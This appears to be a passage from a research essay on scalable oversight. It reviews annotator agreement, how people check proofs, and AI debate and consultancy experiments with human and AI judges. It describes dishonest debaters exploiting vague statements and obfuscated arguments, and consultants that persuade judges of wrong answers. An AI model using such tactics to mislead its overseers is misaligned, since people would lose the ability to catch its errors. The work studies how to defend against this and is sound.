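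Another philosopher, Michael Cholbi, concludes that moral experts are useless because only people who don't need their advice can identify them. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete moral novice. People who know that they tend to be insensitive about race can ask a friend whose judgement they have found sound on other matters. If an adviser keeps raising objections that a person accepts after thinking them over, that person has a reason to trust the adviser's judgement above their own.

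All these methods rely on the judge's own moral sense, so they work worst for the people who most need help. Nguyen's example is a member of the Ku Klux Klan, who will probably choose an adviser with similar views and become worse. This can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Experts also can't settle a moral dispute between two camps, since each camp will recognise different people as experts. Levy made a similar argument about credentials in science, but there a bridge that stands or a forecast that fails can sometimes settle the dispute.

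Lay judges may also be as well placed as anyone, because there may be no such thing as moral expertise. This argument is strongest for claims like the resident's. A traffic engineer knows far more than a lay judge about how many injuries a speed limit prevents, but engineering training doesn't cover how many extra minutes of driving are worth accepting to prevent one. The people who drive on and cross those streets know best how much a minute or a safer crossing matters to them, which is a good reason to let them decide. They may still decide badly, since someone who always drives may have little idea what it's like to cross the road with a pushchair.

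Experience seems to affect value judgements. *DisaBench* (2026) tests how language models treat disabled people. Its annotators gave the highest ratings to the kinds of harm closest to their own experience of disability. They may have recognised harms that other people miss, or given extra weight to harms they had suffered themselves. The ratings can't show which, because there is no independent measure of how harmful a response is.

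Researchers can't settle this disagreement by experiment either, because measuring how often lay judges get value claims right requires a ground truth, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists. Anyone who has to rely on lay verdicts should probably plan for Nguyen's view, because if it is correct, a panel can be wrong about a value without anybody being able to prove it. Whichever view is right, a recommendation also depends on facts, which can be separated from the value.

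### Splitting a recommendation

Fact-checkers can often make a value judgement checkable by asking what a vague word means. The Journal FactCheck's *How do I know when a claim can be fact-checked?* (2024), a guide from an Irish news site, explains that a checker can investigate whether Ireland's obesity rate is 30%, but not whether it is "not good enough", because nobody has said what would be good enough. In 2022 the Irish politician Leo Varadkar claimed that his government had done "a lot more" than the UK's about the cost of living. The site's journalists could assess this only after his office explained what he meant.

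A recommendation can be split in the same way into a *standard*, which states when the action would be right, and the facts that decide whether the case meets it. One resident's standard might be that the city should extend the speed limit if this adds no more than 2,000 hours of driving time for each injury it prevents. Another resident might accept up to 10,000 hours.

Suppose that the limit would be extended to streets with 300 injuries and 3 million car journeys a year, and that it would make each journey a minute longer. That comes to 50,000 extra hours of driving a year. Whether the city should go ahead then depends on how many injuries the limit prevents:

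| Effect of the limit | Injuries prevented per year | Extra driving per injury prevented | Resident who accepts 2,000 hours | Resident who accepts 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% fewer injuries | 54 | About 930 hours | Extend | Extend |
| 3% fewer injuries | 9 | About 5,600 hours | Don't extend | Extend |
| No effect | 0 | No injuries prevented | Don't extend | Don't extend |

The two residents reach different conclusions only if the effect is small. If the limit prevents 18% of injuries, both should want to extend it, and if it prevents none, neither should, so they can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on what an injury is worth. The earlier comparison with similar streets suggested an effect of about 3%, which is where their values matter most, but the data were also consistent with no effect. The split therefore doesn't make the recommendation easy to check, because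 anyone who applies either standard still has to settle the causal claim.

The standard also contains value judgements. Counting injuries gives a bruise the same weight as a broken back, and counting hours of delay gives a commuter's hour the same weight as an ambulance's. A judge who checks only the arithmetic will overlook these choices. Someone who has seen the results could also set the limit at 1,000 or 6,000 hours to get the answer they want, so the residents should agree on the standard before they see the figures.

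Some people will refuse to trade injuries against hours, whatever the rate. A parent may think that children are owed a safe walk to school however much it delays drivers. That view can also be written as a rule, for example that every street within 300 metres of a school should have the lower limit. This rule is easier to apply than the other standards because a judge needs only a map and a ruler.

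In each case, the judge checks a conditional claim, that the city should extend the limit if one accepts the standard. A resident who rejects the standard can accept the check as correct and still oppose the extension. Someone still has to argue for the standard itself, because the facts about the streets don't establish it.

### What agreement under a written standard proves

Written standards are common in AI development, where companies pay people to label text as hateful or harmful. Röttger and colleagues tested how much such a standard affects agreement. They divided 60 annotators at random into three groups of 20 and asked all of them to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

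| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa (agreement corrected for chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Giving annotators a short definition didn't help. They disagreed about much the same posts as annotators who gave their personal view, so they were probably relying on their own opinions too. A protocol that gives its judges a one-line definition of "harmful" may likewise end up measuring their personal opinions.

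The detailed guidelines worked far better, but a kappa of 0.78 shows only that people can apply them consistently, not that they draw the line in the right place. If the guidelines had drawn the line elsewhere, the annotators might have agreed just as well while labelling many posts differently. Fox and colleagues' AI reviewer likewise confirmed far more suspected errors in medical notes under a looser standard.

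Detailed guidelines make it possible to find mistakes. If people apply the same written rule to a post and disagree, somebody has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and its writers can look at the post to find out which. If they were giving their personal views instead, different answers could all be correct reports of what each person thinks. Critics can also read a written rule and object to it, whereas they would have to guess at the standard behind unexplained labels. But no set of guidelines covers every case, and the writers may leave out the views of people the guidelines affect.

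Without detailed guidelines, a majority vote can remove random mistakes, but it also removes minority views that may not be mistakes. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A panel of mostly such annotators might agree closely and outvote the people best able to explain what a phrase means.

Recent studies of harm labels mostly report modest agreement, though they use different statistics and mixes of cases. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people from 30 demographic groups gave 31,980 ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. The reliability between raters was only 0.24. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), kappa was 0.55 for whether a prompt was harmful, although the researchers had chosen borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. *Beyond Right and Wrong*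 (2026) found moderate agreement when people judged reactions to everyday breaches of social norms, with more agreement about behaviour than about emotions.

Agreement can also be high. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports generally strong agreement about how harmful AI responses were. Some of the responses were refusals, which are probably easy to rate. People also tend to agree about extreme cases. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people everywhere considered support for mass murder very harmful, but opinions about sexually explicit language varied widely between countries.

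Much of the remaining disagreement is systematic. *PluriHarms* (Collins, Sap and Levine, 2026) selected prompts on which people often disagree and found that raters' characteristics, such as education and experience of toxic content, helped explain the differences in their ratings. Adding raters with similar backgrounds would make the average steadier but wouldn't add the views of people with different backgrounds.

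The disability test shows how much can depend on the way researchers resolve such disagreements. Pairs of annotators labelled 525 prompts and responses as harmful or safe, with an average kappa of 0.31. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure, or ignoring disabled people (0.18). The annotators disagreed on 143 of the 525, and a fifth rater decided those cases, labelling 57 harmful and 86 safe. They agreed on the other 382 and labelled 17.5% of them, or about 67, harmful. So 57 of the roughly 124 harmful labels in the final set, or 46%, depended on one person's decision. If a later study used these labels as its ground truth, a judge who disagreed with that person would be marked wrong.

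## Long arguments made of checkable steps

Splitting a question into claims that a lay judge can settle is useful only if the verdicts together give a reliable answer. Suppose an argument's conclusion depends on all 20 of its steps, and a judge rules correctly on each step 98% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of 20 correct rulings is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For 100 steps, it is 13%. To get all 20 right 95% of the time, the judge would have to rule correctly on about 99.7% of individual steps.

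Even 98% accuracy is optimistic for many tasks. The experienced raters who compared clauses of a summary with its source judged 93% of them correctly. At that rate, the chance of getting 20 rulings right is 23% if errors are independent. Errors with a common cause would affect fewer arguments, because they would tend to fall in the same ones.

The harm also depends on which kind of error the judge makes. A judge who rejects 2% of true steps will reject a sound 20-step argument a third of the time, and a longer one more often. The chance of accepting a false argument doesn't grow with length in this way, because an argument with exactly one false step passes only if the judge misses that step. But the online workers who checked two sentences against a spreadsheet rarely flagged a correct figure and overlooked 58% of the wrong ones, so a judge like them would accept most arguments with a single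 false step.

A judge also has to check that the steps, if true, establish the conclusion. Research on mathematical proofs suggests that people often skip this check.

### How people read proofs

A proof should be ideal for step-by-step checking, since each line follows from earlier ones and the reader needs no outside evidence. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight undergraduates taking a course on writing proofs. The students read four short arguments, written by earlier students, for the theorem that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Only one of the arguments was a proof.

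On first reading, 15 of the students' 32 judgments were right, 8 were wrong, and 9 were "unsure". After answering the interviewer's questions and rereading all four arguments, they got 26 right. The interviewer no longer accepted "unsure" by then, but guessing in those nine cases would have added only four or five correct answers. The interviewer, who also taught the course, never told them which arguments were proofs, so being made to look again seems to have helped a good deal.

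One of the false proofs starts with a number n whose square is a multiple of 3. It then states that n = 3m and calculates n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²). The algebra is correct, but the proof assumes n = 3m, which is what it had to prove. At first, four of the eight students accepted this argument and two rejected it. One student liked it because she could "see it better than the rest". By the end, seven rejected it, but only two noticed that it proved the reverse of the theorem. Those two were also the only students who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview. With eight students, this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, spotting a flaw in the structure of an argument may take some of the skill needed to construct a valid one, and lay judges usually lack that skill.

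Most of the students said they went through a proof line by line, checking that each statement followed and that the calculations were right. Most of the errors they found were of that kind, such as using one letter for two different numbers.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians as they judged six short arguments. Both groups took about the same time. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and mathematicians 45%, so the mathematicians spent more of it on the words, which carry most of the logic. The mathematicians also moved between lines about 50% more often than the students, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. They did this especially where a line needed an unstated reason, probably because they were trying to supply it.

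One of the arguments had nine lines and one false statement: every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected this argument, but only 55% of the students did. Anyone who can divide can confirm the counterexample, but it is harder to suspect the line enough to look for one.

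Mathematicians don't always agree, though. Those in the eye-movement experiment split six to six over another of the arguments. One thought it was probably valid but worried about how many assumptions it left unstated. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about one calculus argument and again found substantial disagreement. Those who had accepted it usually kept their verdict after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. They seem to have had a different view of how much a proof may leave out, and evidently hadn't just overlooked the problem.

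This disagreement may be limited to unusual cases. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed 94 mathematicians five arguments and found strong agreement about the typical ones. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% a visual one, while more than 98% agreed about each of the other three. Still, an oversight protocol should probably specify how much a step may leave unstated. Otherwise two careful judges could read the same correct lines and disagree about whether they amount to an argument.

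### Judges who see only one step

If nobody can reliably check a long argument alone, different people could each check one step. The research organisation Ought (2020) tried this with short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps.

Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Judging the arguments step by step was more accurate, whether the main claim had one layer of supporting claims or those claims had support of their own. When the method worked, it was because somebody noticed an implausible step in the argument for a false claim. Ought concluded that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from some invalid ones, but warned that the experiment had methodological limitations.

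The result is encouraging, since these judges had so little information. But a judge who sees only one step can't tell whether a later step uses the same word in a different sense, or whether the argument is circular, so somebody also has to check how the steps fit together. In the false proof about multiples of 3, a mathematician who saw only the step from "n² is a multiple of 3" to "n = 3m" might well pass it, because n is a multiple of 3 whenever n² is. The step is a mistake only in an argument that is meant to prove that fact.

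### Flaws that neither side can locate

Debate is another way to spare the judge from reading a whole argument, because an opponent points to the weak step and the judge checks only that step. In the prime-counting example from the original debate paper, Bob can always say which half of Alice's count is wrong, because he can count the primes himself. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) tested whether debate also works when people argue about physics problems in front of lay judges. The first judges, who were paid online workers, did poorly, apparently in part because they were inattentive. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

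Early on, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and later give it whichever meaning best suited the point under discussion. Barnes and Christiano responded with a form of cross-examination. When an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater at that point. The opponent can question the copy later and show the judge any contradiction. The copy has no information about where the debate went next, so it can't adjust its answer to suit. People can't be copied, so in the human debates a teammate who had read only as far as the original statement could answer instead.

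Cross-examination didn't help with a deeper problem, which the researchers call *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters know that an argument's conclusion is wrong, so the argument must have a flaw, but neither knows where it is. For example, a quick test can show that a large number has factors without finding any of them. If someone claims that the number has no factors below a certain point and none above it, an opponent who has run the test knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, the opponent might have to find a factor, and for some numbers no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, but the flawed arguments in their physics debates had no obvious feature by which a judge could recognize them.

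A judge can find it hard to tell a sound long argument from a flawed one when one debater says the argument is correct and the other says it probably contains an error but can't point to one. Even in a flawed argument, nearly every step the judge examines can be right. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who examines 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If 100 of the steps were false, 20 checks would find at least one 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if random checks would expose a flawed one, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many errors to make its conclusion wrong.

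The honest arguments in these debates often failed that test. In the partly written-out examples, which had around 30 claims each, the debaters' probabilities for a final claim differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too demanding.

Part of the difficulty is that experts can't always spell out the reasons for what they believe. A physicist who has worked on similar problems for years may be rightly 90% confident of an answer but unable to write out an argument that a lay person could verify at every step. The same physicist may sense that an opponent's approach is suspicious but be unable to show the judge why.

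Barnes and Christiano don't report how often such arguments won, and they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Their work shows that the problem arises in ordinary-language debates between people, but not how common it would be in debates between AI systems.

### Probabilities instead of a pointed finger

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He only has to be honest about his uncertainty. In outline, it works like this:

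1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely these claims are to be true, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks a claim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She then breaks that claim down in the same way.
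5. When the claims are small enough, a person judges the last one.

Alice scores points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error. In the last round, the human judge's verdict shows how far off Bob was. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares his probability for a claim with what his new probabilities for its parts imply, so he can't quietly change his position. Later rounds are worth more points, so an honest Alice can make up for earlier losses as the debate nears the judge's verdict.

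Suppose that Alice offers ten claims in support of a false conclusion, that one of them is false, and that neither debater knows which. Under the old rules Bob has to choose one to attack, and nine times out of ten he picks a true one and loses. Under the new rules he can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one at random, says that 90% is too low, and sends it to the judge, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time:

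0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

On average she gains nothing, because she knows no more than Bob about where the flaw is.

Bob can also use this kind of doubt unfairly. If all ten claims are true, he can still say that exactly one is false. He is then only 10 percentage points off on each claim, but completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore works for true answers only if Alice can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to small chances of error in its parts. If the probability of error on every smaller claim is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ (rho) is a limit chosen in advance. For ten claims that must all be true, ρ has to be at least 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast arguments like this with ones that combine a lot of evidence. For example, if the question is whether most studies of a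 drug find that it works, and two-thirds do, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4.

Alice may lose if her answer is true but she has no stable argument for it. An honest Bob can still hold down her average score when her answer is false, even without stability. The protocol thus rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones, which seems the right choice for supervising a system that may be dishonest.

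The guarantee also requires Alice to be able to answer all the smaller claims herself, and it holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob has to adapt to Alice's strategy, so developers would need to train him more often than her. The bound on Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of claims in a round. With ten claims it includes a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion, so Alice would probably have to offer only a few at a time. The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a revised version from July 2026 corrects the error.

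Mathematical proofs remain a bad fit for debate, since one false line can invalidate a whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require software-verifiable proofs for mathematical claims and keep debate for less exact ones.

### Drawing a claim at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and states which of them are true. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those judgments. If it is more sensitive than the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob draws one of the smaller claims at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and Alice breaks that one down the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the claim that is left.

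Bob never needs to know which claim is false. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, a certain number of her answers must be wrong too, and the sensitivity limit ensures that a random draw has a reasonable chance of hitting one. In the speed-limit example, suppose that Alice argues that lower limits usually reduce injuries because most of the 30 cities that tried them saw a reduction:

| Alice's argument | Fewest false claims if her conclusion is wrong | Chance that one draw hits a false claim | Sensitivity (ρ) |
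|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 30 cities saw a reduction, and the majority decides | 5 of the 20 | 25% | 4 |
| 16 of 30 cities saw a reduction, and the majority decides | 1 of the 16 | about 6% | 16 |
| An argument has 20 steps, and the conclusion needs all of them | 1 of the 20 | 5% | 20 |

The chance of catching a false conclusion shrinks with every round. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, a single debate catches one with a probability of at least ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 64. About 200 debates on the same question would raise this to 96%. That requires many human verdicts, but far fewer than checking all 27,000 final claims that three rounds with 30 claims each would produce. The method saves nothing when every one of an argument's 20 steps must hold. Three rounds then produce 8,000 final claims, and a 95% chance of catching a single false one would take about 24,000 debates, three times as many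 verdicts as checking every claim.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each question, and each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that only asks people for verdicts can do much better. Improving on it would require assuming more about how people judge, for example that their verdicts follow a known pattern.

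Both protocols treat the human judge as an *oracle*, a source whose verdict on a final claim counts as the right answer. They therefore assume away the errors that make long arguments hard to check. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of true final claims, an honest Alice would have a 98% chance of at least one rejection over 200 debates, so a single rejection would no longer prove that she was lying. Random draws also can't correct a judge who makes the same mistake every time. If the judge, like the mock jurors who read flawed studies, overlooks a confound in all 20 favourable cities, it makes no difference which city Bob draws.

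The theory also requires a rule, agreed at the start, for how the smaller claims settle the larger one. Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily verify whether a set of claims fits the rule, and Alice loses if she proposes one that doesn't. That assumption may be realistic for a claim about a majority of cities. But the students who accepted the argument about multiples of 3 could follow its algebra and still didn't see that it assumed its conclusion.

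## Help from an opposing advocate or a critic

Those protocols assume that judges don't make certain mistakes that real judges do make, so researchers have also run debates in front of human judges and counted how often those judges pick the right answer. In the speed-limit example, an opponent might help by producing the injury counts for the comparison streets, which the resident never mentioned. The opponent might also point out that the report says injuries "fell", while the resident said the limit "cut" them. The judge already has both sentences, so this objection shows the judge where to look without adding evidence. If opponents only supply missing evidence, a good search tool could replace them, but if they also help judges see what follows from evidence they already have, they make more claims checkable.

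Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in the same position as this judge, although a good model is wrong much less than half the time.

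### Debates about stories the judge has not read

The early experiments used multiple-choice questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and select up to three short supporting passages. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All of them could open the story. Some also saw the passages, and others saw the passages and the arguments. Workers did best with the passages alone and worst with only the story, so the passages helped, but adding the arguments apparently didn't.

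The arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, which might be why they didn't help. The team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but people still did about as well without any arguments.

Debate did better once researchers hid the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people, many of them from a university debating team, argue over the stories. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models. Their human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and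 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

Much of the rise from 60% to 88% must come from access to the story, since the judges who scored 60% saw only the question. The comparison with consultancy is more informative because consultants could quote the story too. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, quotes showed judges 5.8% of the story in an average consultancy and 3.5% in an average debate, but judges did better in debates. The amount of evidence therefore can't explain debate's advantage over consultancy.

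The choice of evidence may explain it. Consultancies led to 25 wrong verdicts, and in about half of them the judge failed to get the key passage out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. An opponent would have had a strong reason to quote it. Michael and colleagues suggest that an opponent also makes a claim more believable by failing to refute it, so debaters need fewer quotations. That inference seems reasonable, but a judge who makes it is partly deferring, because the verdict then rests on the opponent's silence and not on the text.

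An opponent is useful only if it argues well. Debates led to 24 wrong verdicts, and in nearly half of these the honest debater had left out important evidence. In a third, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could answer the judge's final reasoning. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted little and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

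That weakness probably won't last as models improve. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People often already have an opinion about a public controversy, which they rarely do about a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Over 448 debates and 448 consultancies, these participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The AI speakers had reference sources to cite.

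Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancies. The difference was largest for people with mainstream beliefs, who ended at 71% after debates and 56% after consultancies. Sceptics ended at 69% after debates and 64% after consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

The consultancies show how much depends on which answer a single adviser happens to defend:

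| Consultant's answer | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judges who ended up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

A consultant arguing for the wrong answer talked half of the judges out of the right one, and the judges had little idea when this had happened. Rahman and colleagues measured the judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates but 0.335 after consultancies, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

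*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, reports five experiments with 507 people on subjects about which few people have strong views. Each participant chose between two statements about a technology. One choice was whether, in the 1970s, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Participants then either read a three-round debate written by Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned the model as a consultant, and chose again.

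The researchers wanted about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the technology in general, for example that nobody has built an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound. They asked the judges about this belief first and, where necessary, removed some responses at random to balance the groups.

| Experiment | Right before | Right after the debate or consultancy |
|---|---|---|
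| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, same question again | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then another question about the same technology | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, followed by a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, followed by a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Guessing between two options would be right 50% of the time, so 57.6% is an improvement but still close to guessing. That figure is 53 of 92 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%.

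The group also started below 50%, so some of the rise could come from people who guessed wrong and then guessed again. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because 19 of the 23 people who changed their answer went from wrong to right. If their changes had nothing to do with the truth, we would expect 13 or 14, since more people started out wrong than right. In the consultancies, 34 of 80 people changed their answer, and 18 of them went from right to wrong.

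Judges whose general belief was false improved, but fewer than half of them reached the right answer. There were 45 of them in the 92-person group, and the number who were right rose from 9 to 20. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy after consultancies, where it rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale although accuracy didn't improve. It was a better guide after debates. Across the groups that had judged a debate alone or before a discussion with other people, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. But only 28% of verdicts were that confident.

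It is unclear how much checking these judges did. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side said that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976, and the other argued that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist in working form. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up. Those who remembered Concorde could check the argument against what they knew, but those who had never heard of it had to decide which speaker sounded more believable. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists verify them.

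### Panels of debate judges

The highest accuracy in the October 2026 experiments came from panels, which the researchers formed by grouping answers already given by three individuals who had read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of the 72 panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, the two methods differed by two panels.

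Voting seems to have improved accuracy about as much as arithmetic predicts. Across the three experiments that supplied the panels, about 59% of individual verdicts were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time. As in the crowd experiments on fact-checking, voting didn't remove errors that most members shared. In the 36 panels where most members had started with a false general belief, even the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time.

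Discussing the debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four people spent three to ten minutes discussing the debate they had read, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Accuracy among people who discussed it with two AI models rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

Panels of AI judges had similar trouble with shared errors. The researchers told some models to hold a false general belief and then let them discuss a debate. Seven copies of one model became slightly less accurate (from 51% to 48%), while seven judges based on different models improved from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had different assigned personalities, so the experiment can't show whether the variety of models or of personalities made the difference. Increasing panels from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy.

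### Advisers who are usually right

Debate can easily outperform a consultant that is wrong half the time. The table of COVID-19 consultancies shows that judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would be 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37%, or about 70%, the same as after a debate. Many AI models are right more than 70% of the time on ordinary questions.

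In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants could have matched that score in a few seconds by accepting every answer. After their research, they were right on 74%, and those who also received AI-written suggestions for what to investigate were right on 73%.

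Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as confirmation. Specialists later reviewed the suggested lines of research for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An opponent who knew where the error was might have helped here, because the participants had the whole web available but didn't know what to search for.

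A smaller test of opposing arguments was inconclusive. An earlier model working alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could chat with it were right 69% of the time. Another group, who also read one AI-written argument for each answer, was right 73% of the time. The arguments may have helped a little, but this group did no better than the model. Recchia and colleagues write that they know of no published test with human judges in which any oversight protocol beat a leading AI model that was free to choose its own answer.

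Oversight is meant to catch the AI model's errors, though, so accuracy alone isn't the right target here. A judge who accepts every answer catches no errors. A protocol that caught some could therefore be worth having even if it also rejected some right answers and overall accuracy stayed the same.

Advisers can also work together. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues had two AI models look for the exact point on which they disagreed, with each free to adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, a weaker AI judge was right 62.1% of the time after these exchanges, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debates. But according to their analysis, when the two models usually end up agreeing, accuracy depends mostly on the models and very little on the judge. A judge who accepts the agreed answer is deferring to the models, which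 is safe only if they are honest, and Jiang and colleagues assume that they are.

### A critic when nothing is hidden

An experiment can show whether an opponent helps with the checking itself only if the judge has all the evidence from the start. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges both with and without all the evidence. Judges did better after a debate than alone when the source text was hidden from them. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where nothing was hidden.

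Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. In their experiments, a strong AI model (the proposer) solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A critic, the same model in a different role, then agreed or disagreed. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was right. Neither role required the model to defend an answer it judged wrong, which makes the consultant in the comparison harder to beat.

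The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. The gains in the table are on a 100-point scale that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves, based on a review of their written reasoning.

| AI judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge did its own checking, without a critic | With a critic |
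|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7 to 14 points, depending on the judge's instructions | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 14 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 16 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programming | None that was significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | None | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to test. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said. In all five pairings, the critic was better at judging solutions than at producing them, so that alone doesn't make a pairing succeed.

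Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about the same. The critic could, for example, name an input on which a program failed, and the judge could work through that input. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one in eight of the logic puzzles alone, but it could still use a critic's objection to a proposed solution. The judge already had the problem and the solution, so the critic helped by making the claim more checkable.

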